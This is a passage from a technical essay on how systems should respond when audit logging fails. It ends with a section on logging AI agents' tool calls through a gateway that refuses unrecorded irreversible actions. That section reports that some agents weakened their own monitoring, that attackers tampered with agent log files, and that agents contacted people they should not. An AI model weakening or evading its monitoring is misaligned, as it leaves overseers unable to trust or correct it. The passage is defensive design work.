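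Two Linux guides also accept a logged warning when an internal queue overflows. STIG Viewer's *TOSS must take appropriate action when the internal event queue is full* (2026) covers the version of Linux for US national laboratories, and STIG Viewer (2026) has a matching rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. Both rules concern the queue the audit daemon uses to send records to another system, not the kernel queue. An overflow there should leave the record on the local disk intact and lose only the site's second copy.

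A rule titled "shut down" can require something milder. The Solaris settings in STIG Viewer's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* (2026) make processes wait, and the machine panics only for events that belong to no process. The command in Tenable's *The macOS system must be configured to shut down upon audit failure* replaces the whole policy line, which also removes `cnt`. Apple has disabled this audit system since macOS 14, so the command has no effect on macOS 15 unless the site has turned auditing back on.

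According to STIG Viewer's *SQL Server must by default shut down upon audit failure* (2025), an audit passes the check only if SQL Server will shut down when that audit fails. A database that refuses only the operations it cannot record therefore fails the check, unless the site's documents give availability precedence. This can push sites away from refusing operations, which is the best response, because they must declare that they value availability more than a complete trail, even though refusal also protects the trail.

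### Outages get reported and gaps do not

Users complain within minutes when a server halts, but a missing audit record may never be noticed. Red Hat's *When audit has "admin_space_left_action = halt", the system is halted* describes how to reproduce a problem that administrators can face if they follow the stricter CIS rule. The steps are to create a 1-gigabyte audit volume, put a 970-megabyte dummy file on it and restart. In Red Hat's test, the machine switched itself off less than four seconds into startup, and no reason appeared on the console.

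The audit daemon had logged that it was halting the system, but only in the system journal, which most machines do not keep across a restart. According to the report, solving the problem usually required Red Hat's support staff, who also struggled with it. Red Hat classed the bug as major and has since fixed it in version 10. Its support note on abrupt audit shutdowns covers every major release from 6 to 10, so the problem is old.

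An administrator who had left the default in place would have had a working server and a warning in a log, so most people would conclude that they should never turn the halt on again. Microsoft's articles on locked mailboxes, failing websites and domain controllers exist because customers' machines halted. Customers who lost records had no outage to report, and some of them may have been harmed more, so complaints are a poor measure of which choice does more harm.

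Faults in the halt itself, such as the two that Microsoft fixed in Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, have given operators another reason to distrust it. An operator who accepts outages as a consequence of the halt expects it to work when the system cannot write audit records.

### Damage, dependent machines and floods

An abrupt stop can damage data, as Microsoft warns, but neither Microsoft nor CIS gives any figure for how often this happens. The risk is an argument against the Windows halt and a Linux kernel panic. It is a much weaker argument against an orderly shutdown by the audit daemon, and no argument against refusing a single action.

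There is better evidence that a stop can spread to other systems. A locked domain controller stops exchanging changes with its partners, and the 2024 fault in Amazon's logging service froze customers' programs that were otherwise working. The harm from a halt therefore depends on what relies on the machine. Halting a file server that one department uses during office hours may lose that department a morning, while halting the server that checks everyone's password may lose the whole company a working day.

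CIS's argument about floods supports availability less well, because a flood can also hide a thief's activity on a server that drops records, as tests by Jiang and colleagues showed. The argument for staying up is strongest for a public website, where any anonymous visitor may be able to generate records. On an internal payroll server, a flood has to come from someone with an account or from a machine inside the network, so theft is the greater worry.

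### Trails that nobody reads

Some operators may accept gaps because nobody reads the records anyway. Direct evidence for this is scarce, but DISA's Windows 2003 rule hints at it, since DISA would not have needed to ask for "provable procedures" for noticing a stopped log if every site read its logs. LaForest cited legal and compliance reasons in his request to MongoDB's developers, which suggests that some organizations keep the trail mainly to satisfy an auditor.

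If the company never reads its trail, a gap does no immediate harm. The trail may even continue to deter misuse, because staff who don't know about the gap still expect their actions to be recorded. But when the payroll appears on a public website, the company will want the records for one particular night, and it can't know beforehand which night. A company that rarely reads its trail can therefore expect most gaps to do little harm, but it still has reason to consider how much harm the worst one could do.

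### A break-even calculation

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a halt of the payroll server costs $100,000 in delayed salaries, overtime and lost work. Suppose also that a gap in the trail might hide a theft that costs $2,000,000, and that a complete trail, or a halt, would have prevented that loss. Halting is the cheaper choice if the chance that a gap hides such a theft is greater than

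> cost of a halt ÷ loss that the gap hides = 100,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 5%

| Chance that the gap hides the theft | Expected loss from the gap | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | Keep running |
| 5% | $100,000 | Equal |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | Halt |

If a badly chosen audit rule filled the disk, the chance of a serious loss may be about one in a thousand, and a halt would cost fifty times as much as the gap in the records it prevents. This calculation favors the shipped defaults. If an intruder stopped the audit daemon to work unseen, the chance might be 50 percent, and halting is clearly better.

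The operator has to choose the setting before knowing what will cause a failure. Suppose accidental gaps in the audit trail hide a theft one time in a thousand and deliberate ones half the time. If intruders cause one failure in a hundred, a gap has about a 0.6 percent chance of hiding a theft and an expected cost of about $12,000. Keeping the server running is then much cheaper than halting it. Halting becomes the better policy only when intruders cause nearly one failure in ten.

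If the server can refuse access to the payroll files and keep everything else running, failing closed might cost only $5,000, and the break-even chance falls to 0.25 percent. Intruders cause one failure in a hundred, which is above that threshold, so refusing payroll access is better than either halting or carrying on unrecorded. The usual comparison between a halt and a gap leaves out this option, which makes availability look better than it is.

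Several things can shift the threshold:

- The $2,000,000 should include only losses that a complete trail or a halt would have avoided. If that is a quarter of the total, the threshold for halting rises to 20 percent.
- If one halt in twenty damages a database that costs $400,000 to repair, the average cost of a halt rises to $120,000 and the threshold to 6 percent.
- If a regulator charges $50,000 for any gap, whatever it hides, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent.
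- If an intruder has administrator rights and can turn the halt off first, the halt prevents less than the calculation assumes.

An operator can also use clues about the cause of a failure to choose a response. A disk that fills during a backup, just after someone added an audit rule, probably filled by accident. An audit daemon that stops outside planned maintenance is more suspicious. NIST's AU-5 allows an organization to set a different response for each kind of failure. But an intruder who knows which failures the operator tolerates will try to cause one, for example by filling the disk. A separate audit volume and limits on each user's activity make that harder.

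### Where completeness won

Some organizations and products put the record ahead of availability. Sun's evaluated version of Trusted Solaris suspended work when it could not record it, and Vault still refuses requests that it cannot log. DISA's current guides call by default for a panic on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and a shutdown of SQL Server. In most of these cases, someone other than the operator wants the record, such as an official who accepts the system's risks. Someone who has to answer for gaps in the record but not for outages will naturally weigh the two differently from the administrator who gets the complaints about outages.

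Settings that halt a system when it cannot write audit records do not necessarily belong on the most important systems. According to a comment in DISA's SQL Server rule, complete audit records will most likely be the top priority on systems below Mission Assurance Category I, the highest level of a Defense Department scale for how much a mission depends on a system. A system that commanders need at every moment cannot stop because a disk is full, though a records database often can. The rule also requires enough auditing capacity to avoid a shutdown "in all but the most extreme situations", so a site that chooses to fail closed should budget for larger disks and faster collectors.

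Microsoft's cloud services were a large example of the opposite choice in 2024. According to Stewart, in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, a software bug prevented the consistent collection of customers' logs between September 2 and September 19. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* reports that some services were affected until early October. A fix for a different problem in the log collection service caused the fault, which stopped some of Microsoft's monitoring agents from uploading data properly. Microsoft said no attack was involved, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs*.

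The products themselves kept running. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, which handles accounts and sign-ins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for signs of attack, among those that lost data. The loss therefore affected live detection as well as later investigations, because Sentinel could not raise an alarm in time about a suspicious sign-in that never reached it. Nobody knows how many intrusions went unnoticed, because the logs that would have shown them are missing. Microsoft fixed the problem by rolling back a change to the service and said it had informed every affected customer.

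Customers had not chosen this trade-off and had no setting to refuse it. About five weeks earlier, a fault at Amazon had frozen programs that waited for its log service. That fault lasted less than seven hours, whereas Microsoft's services kept losing records for more than two weeks.

Halting would still have been the wrong response for Microsoft, since blocking Entra sign-ins would have locked customers out of their own systems. DISA's second approved response fits the fault much better. If the agents had kept their records locally until uploads resumed, customers would still have received the logs, though late.

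## Agent action logs: refusing tool calls that cannot be recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read a file, send an email or pay a bill. Its action log is the audit trail of those calls. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, staff use the log to find out what it did, on whose behalf and with whose approval.

An agent's calls can pass through a tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. If the gateway cannot record a payment, it can refuse that one call and leave the machine and every other agent running, much as Vault and Kubernetes's strict mode refuse requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) for deciding what an agent may do at each tool call, because holding a credential does not show that a particular action is part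 of the agent's task. The gateway also has the tool's name and arguments at that point, so it can write a useful record before the call runs.

### Few calls with large effects

An agent's log is much smaller than an operating system's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and its recorder needs 512 bytes per call. Ten thousand calls would take about 5 megabytes, whereas auditd wrote 26 gigabytes in three minutes in the mail-server test by Sekar and colleagues. Full copies of documents and replies need more space, but agents' calls alone are unlikely to overflow a queue or fill a disk. Logging is more likely to fail because the log store is down, the network has a fault, a file permission is wrong or another program has filled the disk.

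A single tool call can have a much larger effect than a single system call, and it may be impossible to undo. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) calls an action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy. A change to a file is reversible if the software holds it in a buffer until somebody confirms it. Sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from a server outside the company's control are irreversible.

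A tool call can also hide many smaller actions. If an agent runs a script, the gateway records the command but not the files that the script opens. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) monitored agents from the Linux kernel to see what they did, and had to follow child processes and containers to avoid missing anything. A site that lets agents run commands therefore needs the operating system's audit trail as well as the gateway's log.

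### Logs that agents can change

In many current systems, the agent's own software keeps the log in a place the agent can reach. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source personal agents that work with their owner's files and chat accounts. They write that most agents use a simple log file, which malicious tools can overwrite. In tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts.

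*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which also compares agents with operating systems, matches the audit daemon to the agent's transcript and notes that the agent being audited writes that transcript. Changing the transcript can also affect what the agent does next, because the software relies on it when resuming a session. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the recorder has to run outside the agent, where the agent cannot change the recorder's files or settings.

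Other logs lack details that an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but not its arguments or results. An investigator could tell that the agent had queried the customer database, but not whose records it had seen. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail with an entry before each action and another if the action fails. Its sample code stores the function's name but not its arguments. The code also does nothing if the log store rejects an entry, so the action would presumably go ahead.

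Draft standards have similar gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) examines an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to tools, is more useful for matching records because it has separate identifiers for the draft of a write and its execution. It also requires a reason code when the system denies a request.

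### Unaltered logs that are incomplete

Some logs lack whole events. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses, the programs that pass a model's calls to its tools and return the results to it, on fourteen programming tasks. They also kept a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between it and the model.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls did not run, so the logs were missing only attempted actions. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with outside records and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

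Cryptographic protection does not detect content that was omitted or invented when the log was written. In a hash chain, each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing a record later breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, another programming agent, then made aider omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed verification because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

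Careful reading misses many altered logs. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. One AI model flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Human readers, working in threes and deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the originals. In a separate set of runs, an automatic comparison with the outside record caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

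Yue Zhao gives a short proof that the outside record is necessary. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can confirm from the log alone that every email had approval, even if all its signatures are valid. One recorded email without approval is enough to disprove that every email had approval, provided the list of approvals is complete.

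None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A tool gateway can keep an independent record if the agent's software cannot write to that record. But the gateway does not record actions that bypass it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave completeness out of their recorder's aims.

Therefore, only the gateway should hold the bank and email credentials. Otherwise, an agent could contact the bank directly after the gateway refuses its payment. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked sent messages to people they should not have contacted.

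### What OpenTelemetry does when its queue is full

Many developers trace agents with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software runs. It represents each operation, such as a tool call, as a span with a start and an end. Programs usually put finished spans in a memory queue and send them in batches. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, the batching component drops spans once the queue reaches its maximum size, 2,048 by default. Tool calls continue even when their spans are dropped, so the tracing fails open.

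Debian's copy of *batch_span_processor.go*, the version for the Go programming language, has an option called `BlockOnQueueFull`, off by default, that makes the program wait for space in the queue instead of dropping spans. Turning it on prevents losses from a full queue but does not provide an intent record, because a span enters the queue only when its operation has finished, after the agent has already made the payment.

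Spans can also be lost when the queue is nearly empty. The Go version clears each batch after trying to export it, even if the export fails, and leaves any retries to the exporter. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* gives a default delay of five seconds between batches. If an agent pays a supplier and its program crashes three seconds later, the span for the payment may never be exported.

These losses are easy to miss. According to pkg.go.dev's *Modified Batch Span Processor* (2025), the original Go component does not publish a metric for dropped spans, and the modified version exists to add one. OpenSearch recommends watching the number of spans dropped by the Collector, a separate program that receives and forwards them, but that number does not include spans lost before they reached it.

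The specification also allows sampling, which keeps only some spans, and limits on what each span can contain. Dropping a few spans does little harm to someone looking for slow operations, but an investigator may need a missing one. A site can use OpenTelemetry to monitor performance and keep the gateway's log separately.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. According to Yue Zhao, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates, replacing the original ones in August 2026 and August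 2027.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that pays approved invoices probably is not.

Article 12 does not mention failed writes and does not require a system to stop when it cannot record an event. Like the C2 audit clause of 1985, it requires the capability to record events, so a company could argue that its system complies as long as logging works under normal conditions. A regulator could reply that a system is no use for identifying risks if it often loses records.

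Standards may eventually settle what to do when a log write fails. Yue Zhao lists an international standard on AI system logging that was at the final-draft stage in September 2026 and a European one that was awaiting approval. Until then, a company that deploys agents has to choose its own response and should document its reasons.

### A protocol for the gateway

The gateway can use the intent and outcome records described earlier. For each irreversible call, it does the following:

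1. It gives the call the next number in the task's sequence and a unique ID.
2. It writes an intent record with the number, the ID, the user, the tool, the exact arguments and any approval, and waits for the log store to confirm that the record is durable.
3. If the store returns an error or does not answer within a set time, such as two seconds, it refuses the call.
4. If the store confirms the record, it carries out the call and passes the ID to the outside service.
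5. It writes an outcome record with the result, or with "unknown" if the service did not answer.
6. If the outcome record cannot be stored, it pauses the task, keeps the outcome in a second store and asks the outside service what happened. When the log store works again, it writes the missing record and marks it as late.

Step 3 rules out an unrecorded payment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes the same rule for security controls in general, allowing an action only if every applicable control has confirmed it. In this protocol, the log store is one of those controls.

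If step 3 times out, the store may still have saved the record just after the gateway stopped waiting. The log would then contain an intent record for a payment that the gateway never attempted. Once the store is working again, the gateway should therefore write an outcome record of "refused, not attempted" for each call it refused. It should not reuse a refused call's number, or two different payments could appear under one number.

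The numbering also has to survive a restart. If the gateway keeps the latest number only in memory, it could start again at 1 and produce duplicates. It can instead save each number to its own disk before using it, or start a new sequence with a new label and record where the old one ended.

By step 6 the payment has already gone out. If the gateway returned an ordinary error, the model might treat the payment as failed and try again, just as a Vault client might request a second certificate. It is safer to hold the reply until the gateway has stored the outcome. The unique ID gives further protection if the bank refuses to pay twice for the same ID.

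Metere's design also links the request, decision and result of each irreversible call by a shared ID. After a run, the software compares the log with what has changed. Every change must match a record of an approved and completed action, and every such record must match a change. If the gateway lost the record of a payment's result, this comparison would find the unmatched payment.

Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 simulated runs, some with a deliberate fault such as a hidden change, an invented record or an action on the wrong target. The comparison found every fault and raised no false alarms, but this is limited evidence because Metere chose faults that the comparison should catch by definition. It checks the type of action and its target but not the content, so a payment of $4,800 would match a record of a $480 payment to the same supplier. A gateway that handles money should also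 compare the amounts.

### A payment that cannot be recorded

Suppose an agent settles a supplier's invoice for $48,000 in five calls:

1. Read the invoice.
2. Look up the supplier's bank details.
3. Mark the invoice as approved in the accounting system.
4. Pay the supplier through the bank.
5. Email the supplier to confirm the payment.

The log store fails at 4 p.m., just after the gateway records the outcome of call 3, and stays down until the next morning. The table compares three responses to the outage.

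| | Drop the records | Refuse the calls | Halt the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 4, the payment | The bank pays | The gateway refuses it | The agent never makes it |
| Call 5, the email | The supplier receives it | The gateway refuses it | The agent never makes it |
| Other agents on the machine | Keep working | Keep working, apart from irreversible calls | Stop |
| Log that evening | Calls 1 to 3 | Calls 1 to 3 | Calls 1 to 3 |
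| Log the next day | Calls 1 to 3 | Calls 1 to 3 and two refusals | Calls 1 to 3 and a restart |

The log is the same that evening under all three responses, although the company has paid $48,000 if the gateway dropped the records and nothing if it refused or halted. In the first case, an employee who found an approved invoice with no payment in the log might pay it again. Refusing and halting both prevent this. Refusing makes the supplier wait a day, while halting also stops agents that were only reading documents. By the break-even calculation, refusing is the better choice because it does so little harm.

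The gateway should refuse the email as well as the payment. An agent that misread the error from call 4 could otherwise tell the supplier that the money was on its way.

The protocol handles a slightly later failure differently. Suppose the store saves the intent record for call 4, then fails while the bank is processing the payment. The bank pays, but the gateway cannot write the outcome. The gateway pauses the task before call 5 and uses the payment's ID to ask the bank about it. If the bank confirms the payment, the gateway writes the late outcome record the next morning and lets the agent send the email. If the bank cannot identify the payment, the outcome stays "unknown" and someone must check the bank statement.

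### Gaps in the middle and missing ends

Numbering tool calls can reveal that a gateway has dropped records. If the log store recovered after the payment (call 4) but before the email (call 5), the log would contain calls 1, 2, 3 and 5. An investigator would know that call 4 was missing, but not that it was a payment.

The gateway has to assign the number before it tries to write the record. If the database numbers records as it stores them, the email becomes call 4 and the log appears complete.

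If the store stays down for the rest of the task, the log ends at call 3 with no gap in the numbering, so an investigator cannot tell whether the agent finished there, crashed or made a hundred more calls.

Hash chains have the same weakness. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted single records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but not at the end, because no later record contained the last record's fingerprint. They closed this gap by grouping records into batches of 100 and keeping a combined fingerprint of each batch. An intruder who controls the machine can still delete the end of the log along with its fingerprints, unless another machine has a copy.

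For tasks that finish, a closing record lets a reader detect when the end of the log is missing. When the agent completes the invoice, the gateway writes that the task is over and that its last call was number 5. If a log has no closing record, either the task is still running or something is missing.

Some agents work for days, so the gateway should also send the latest call number to a separate monitoring machine at regular intervals, for example once a minute. Suppose the log store fails and the gateway drops the records of calls 4 and 5. Within about a minute, the monitoring machine has received the number 5 while the log still ends at 3, so the operator learns that two records are missing. If the gateway itself crashes, the signals stop, and the operator knows roughly when it happened.

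The signals should not go to the same store as the log. If they did, they would stop when the store failed, and the operator would not know how many calls followed.

Nian and colleagues describe a related ambiguity within a task. If a log contains no approval step, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, but consider the problem unsolved. An agent's log could mark the start and end of approvals, retries and work handed to another agent.

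### Which calls can wait for the log

Applying the full protocol to every call would stop agents from doing harmless work whenever the log store was down. Under a tiered rule, the gateway can buffer the records of low-risk reads and log them later, but it refuses any irreversible call that it cannot record first. It can hold reversible changes in a buffer and make them permanent only when the log store works again.

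*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) indicates how the tiers might divide up. Its researchers sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents, into three groups:

- 44 tools read the user's own data and have no effect outside.
- 24 tools write data or act on the outside world.
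- One tool fetches web pages, and an agent can leak data through the address it requests.

They used the groups to decide which calls needed a permission check, not which needed a record. They reasoned that a read an attacker tricks the agent into making does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The same argument supports buffering the records of reads, because the gateway still refuses any unrecorded attempt to send the data out. About a third of the tools would then need a durable record before each call.

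The argument fails when reading the data is itself harmful. A company that audits its payroll wants to know who saw the salaries, even if nobody sent them anywhere. If another company hosts the agent's model, anything the agent reads also goes to that company. Surapani and colleagues treat low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes as calls that need authorization. Reads of payroll or medical files should therefore follow the strict rule, and the buffer for other reads should have a limit, such as 1,000 records or ten minutes.

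Somebody has to classify the tools for each site, and new ones keep appearing. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A gateway should apply the strict rule to any tool that nobody has classified, and to any tool that runs shell commands, because a shell command can read a file or delete it.

#### Added delay

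Waiting for a durable record delays each irreversible call only slightly compared with the time the model takes to respond. Nian and colleagues describe a gateway that checks each call before running it and keeps signed records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for each response. Even if making a durable copy of each record on another machine took a further 50 milliseconds, copying the two records for the invoice payment would add only a tenth of a second.

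Delay matters more when thousands of agents share one log store. The gateway can then write the intent records of several waiting calls in one batch, though each call waits slightly longer.

#### Half-finished tasks

When the gateway refuses call 4, the accounting system still has an approved but unpaid invoice. An employee might assume it was paid. Halting would leave the same problem.

The gateway can reduce the risk by testing the log store before it lets an agent start a task that includes irreversible calls. It can also hold back the approval in call 3 until it has recorded the intent to pay. If a failure still interrupts the task, the gateway should save the task's state and pause it, so that the agent can resume from call 4 without repeating the first three.

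For some tasks, stopping halfway is worse than finishing with a poor record. If an agent has taken a hospital's booking system offline for an update, the call that brings it back should go through even if the log store is down. The operator can list such calls in advance and have the gateway record them in a local file instead. The list should be short, since an attacker would look for a way to exploit it.

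#### Retries that flood the log

A model that receives an error often retries the call, sometimes with slightly different arguments. If the invoice agent retried its payment every two seconds from 4 p.m. until 8 a.m., it would make 28,800 attempts. The records of these attempts would take up only about 15 megabytes, but a hundred agents doing the same would leave nearly three million refusals for an investigator to search.

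After the first refusal, the gateway should block irreversible calls from that task until a test write succeeds, and return an error with an instruction to stop retrying. It can count further attempts and later write the total in a single record. That record should also list each distinct combination of tool and arguments, because a refused payment to an unfamiliar account may mean that somebody has manipulated the agent.

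When the log store recovers, the gateway should release the paused tasks gradually so that they do not overload it again. It should also check that each approval is still valid, since somebody may have paid the supplier by hand overnight.
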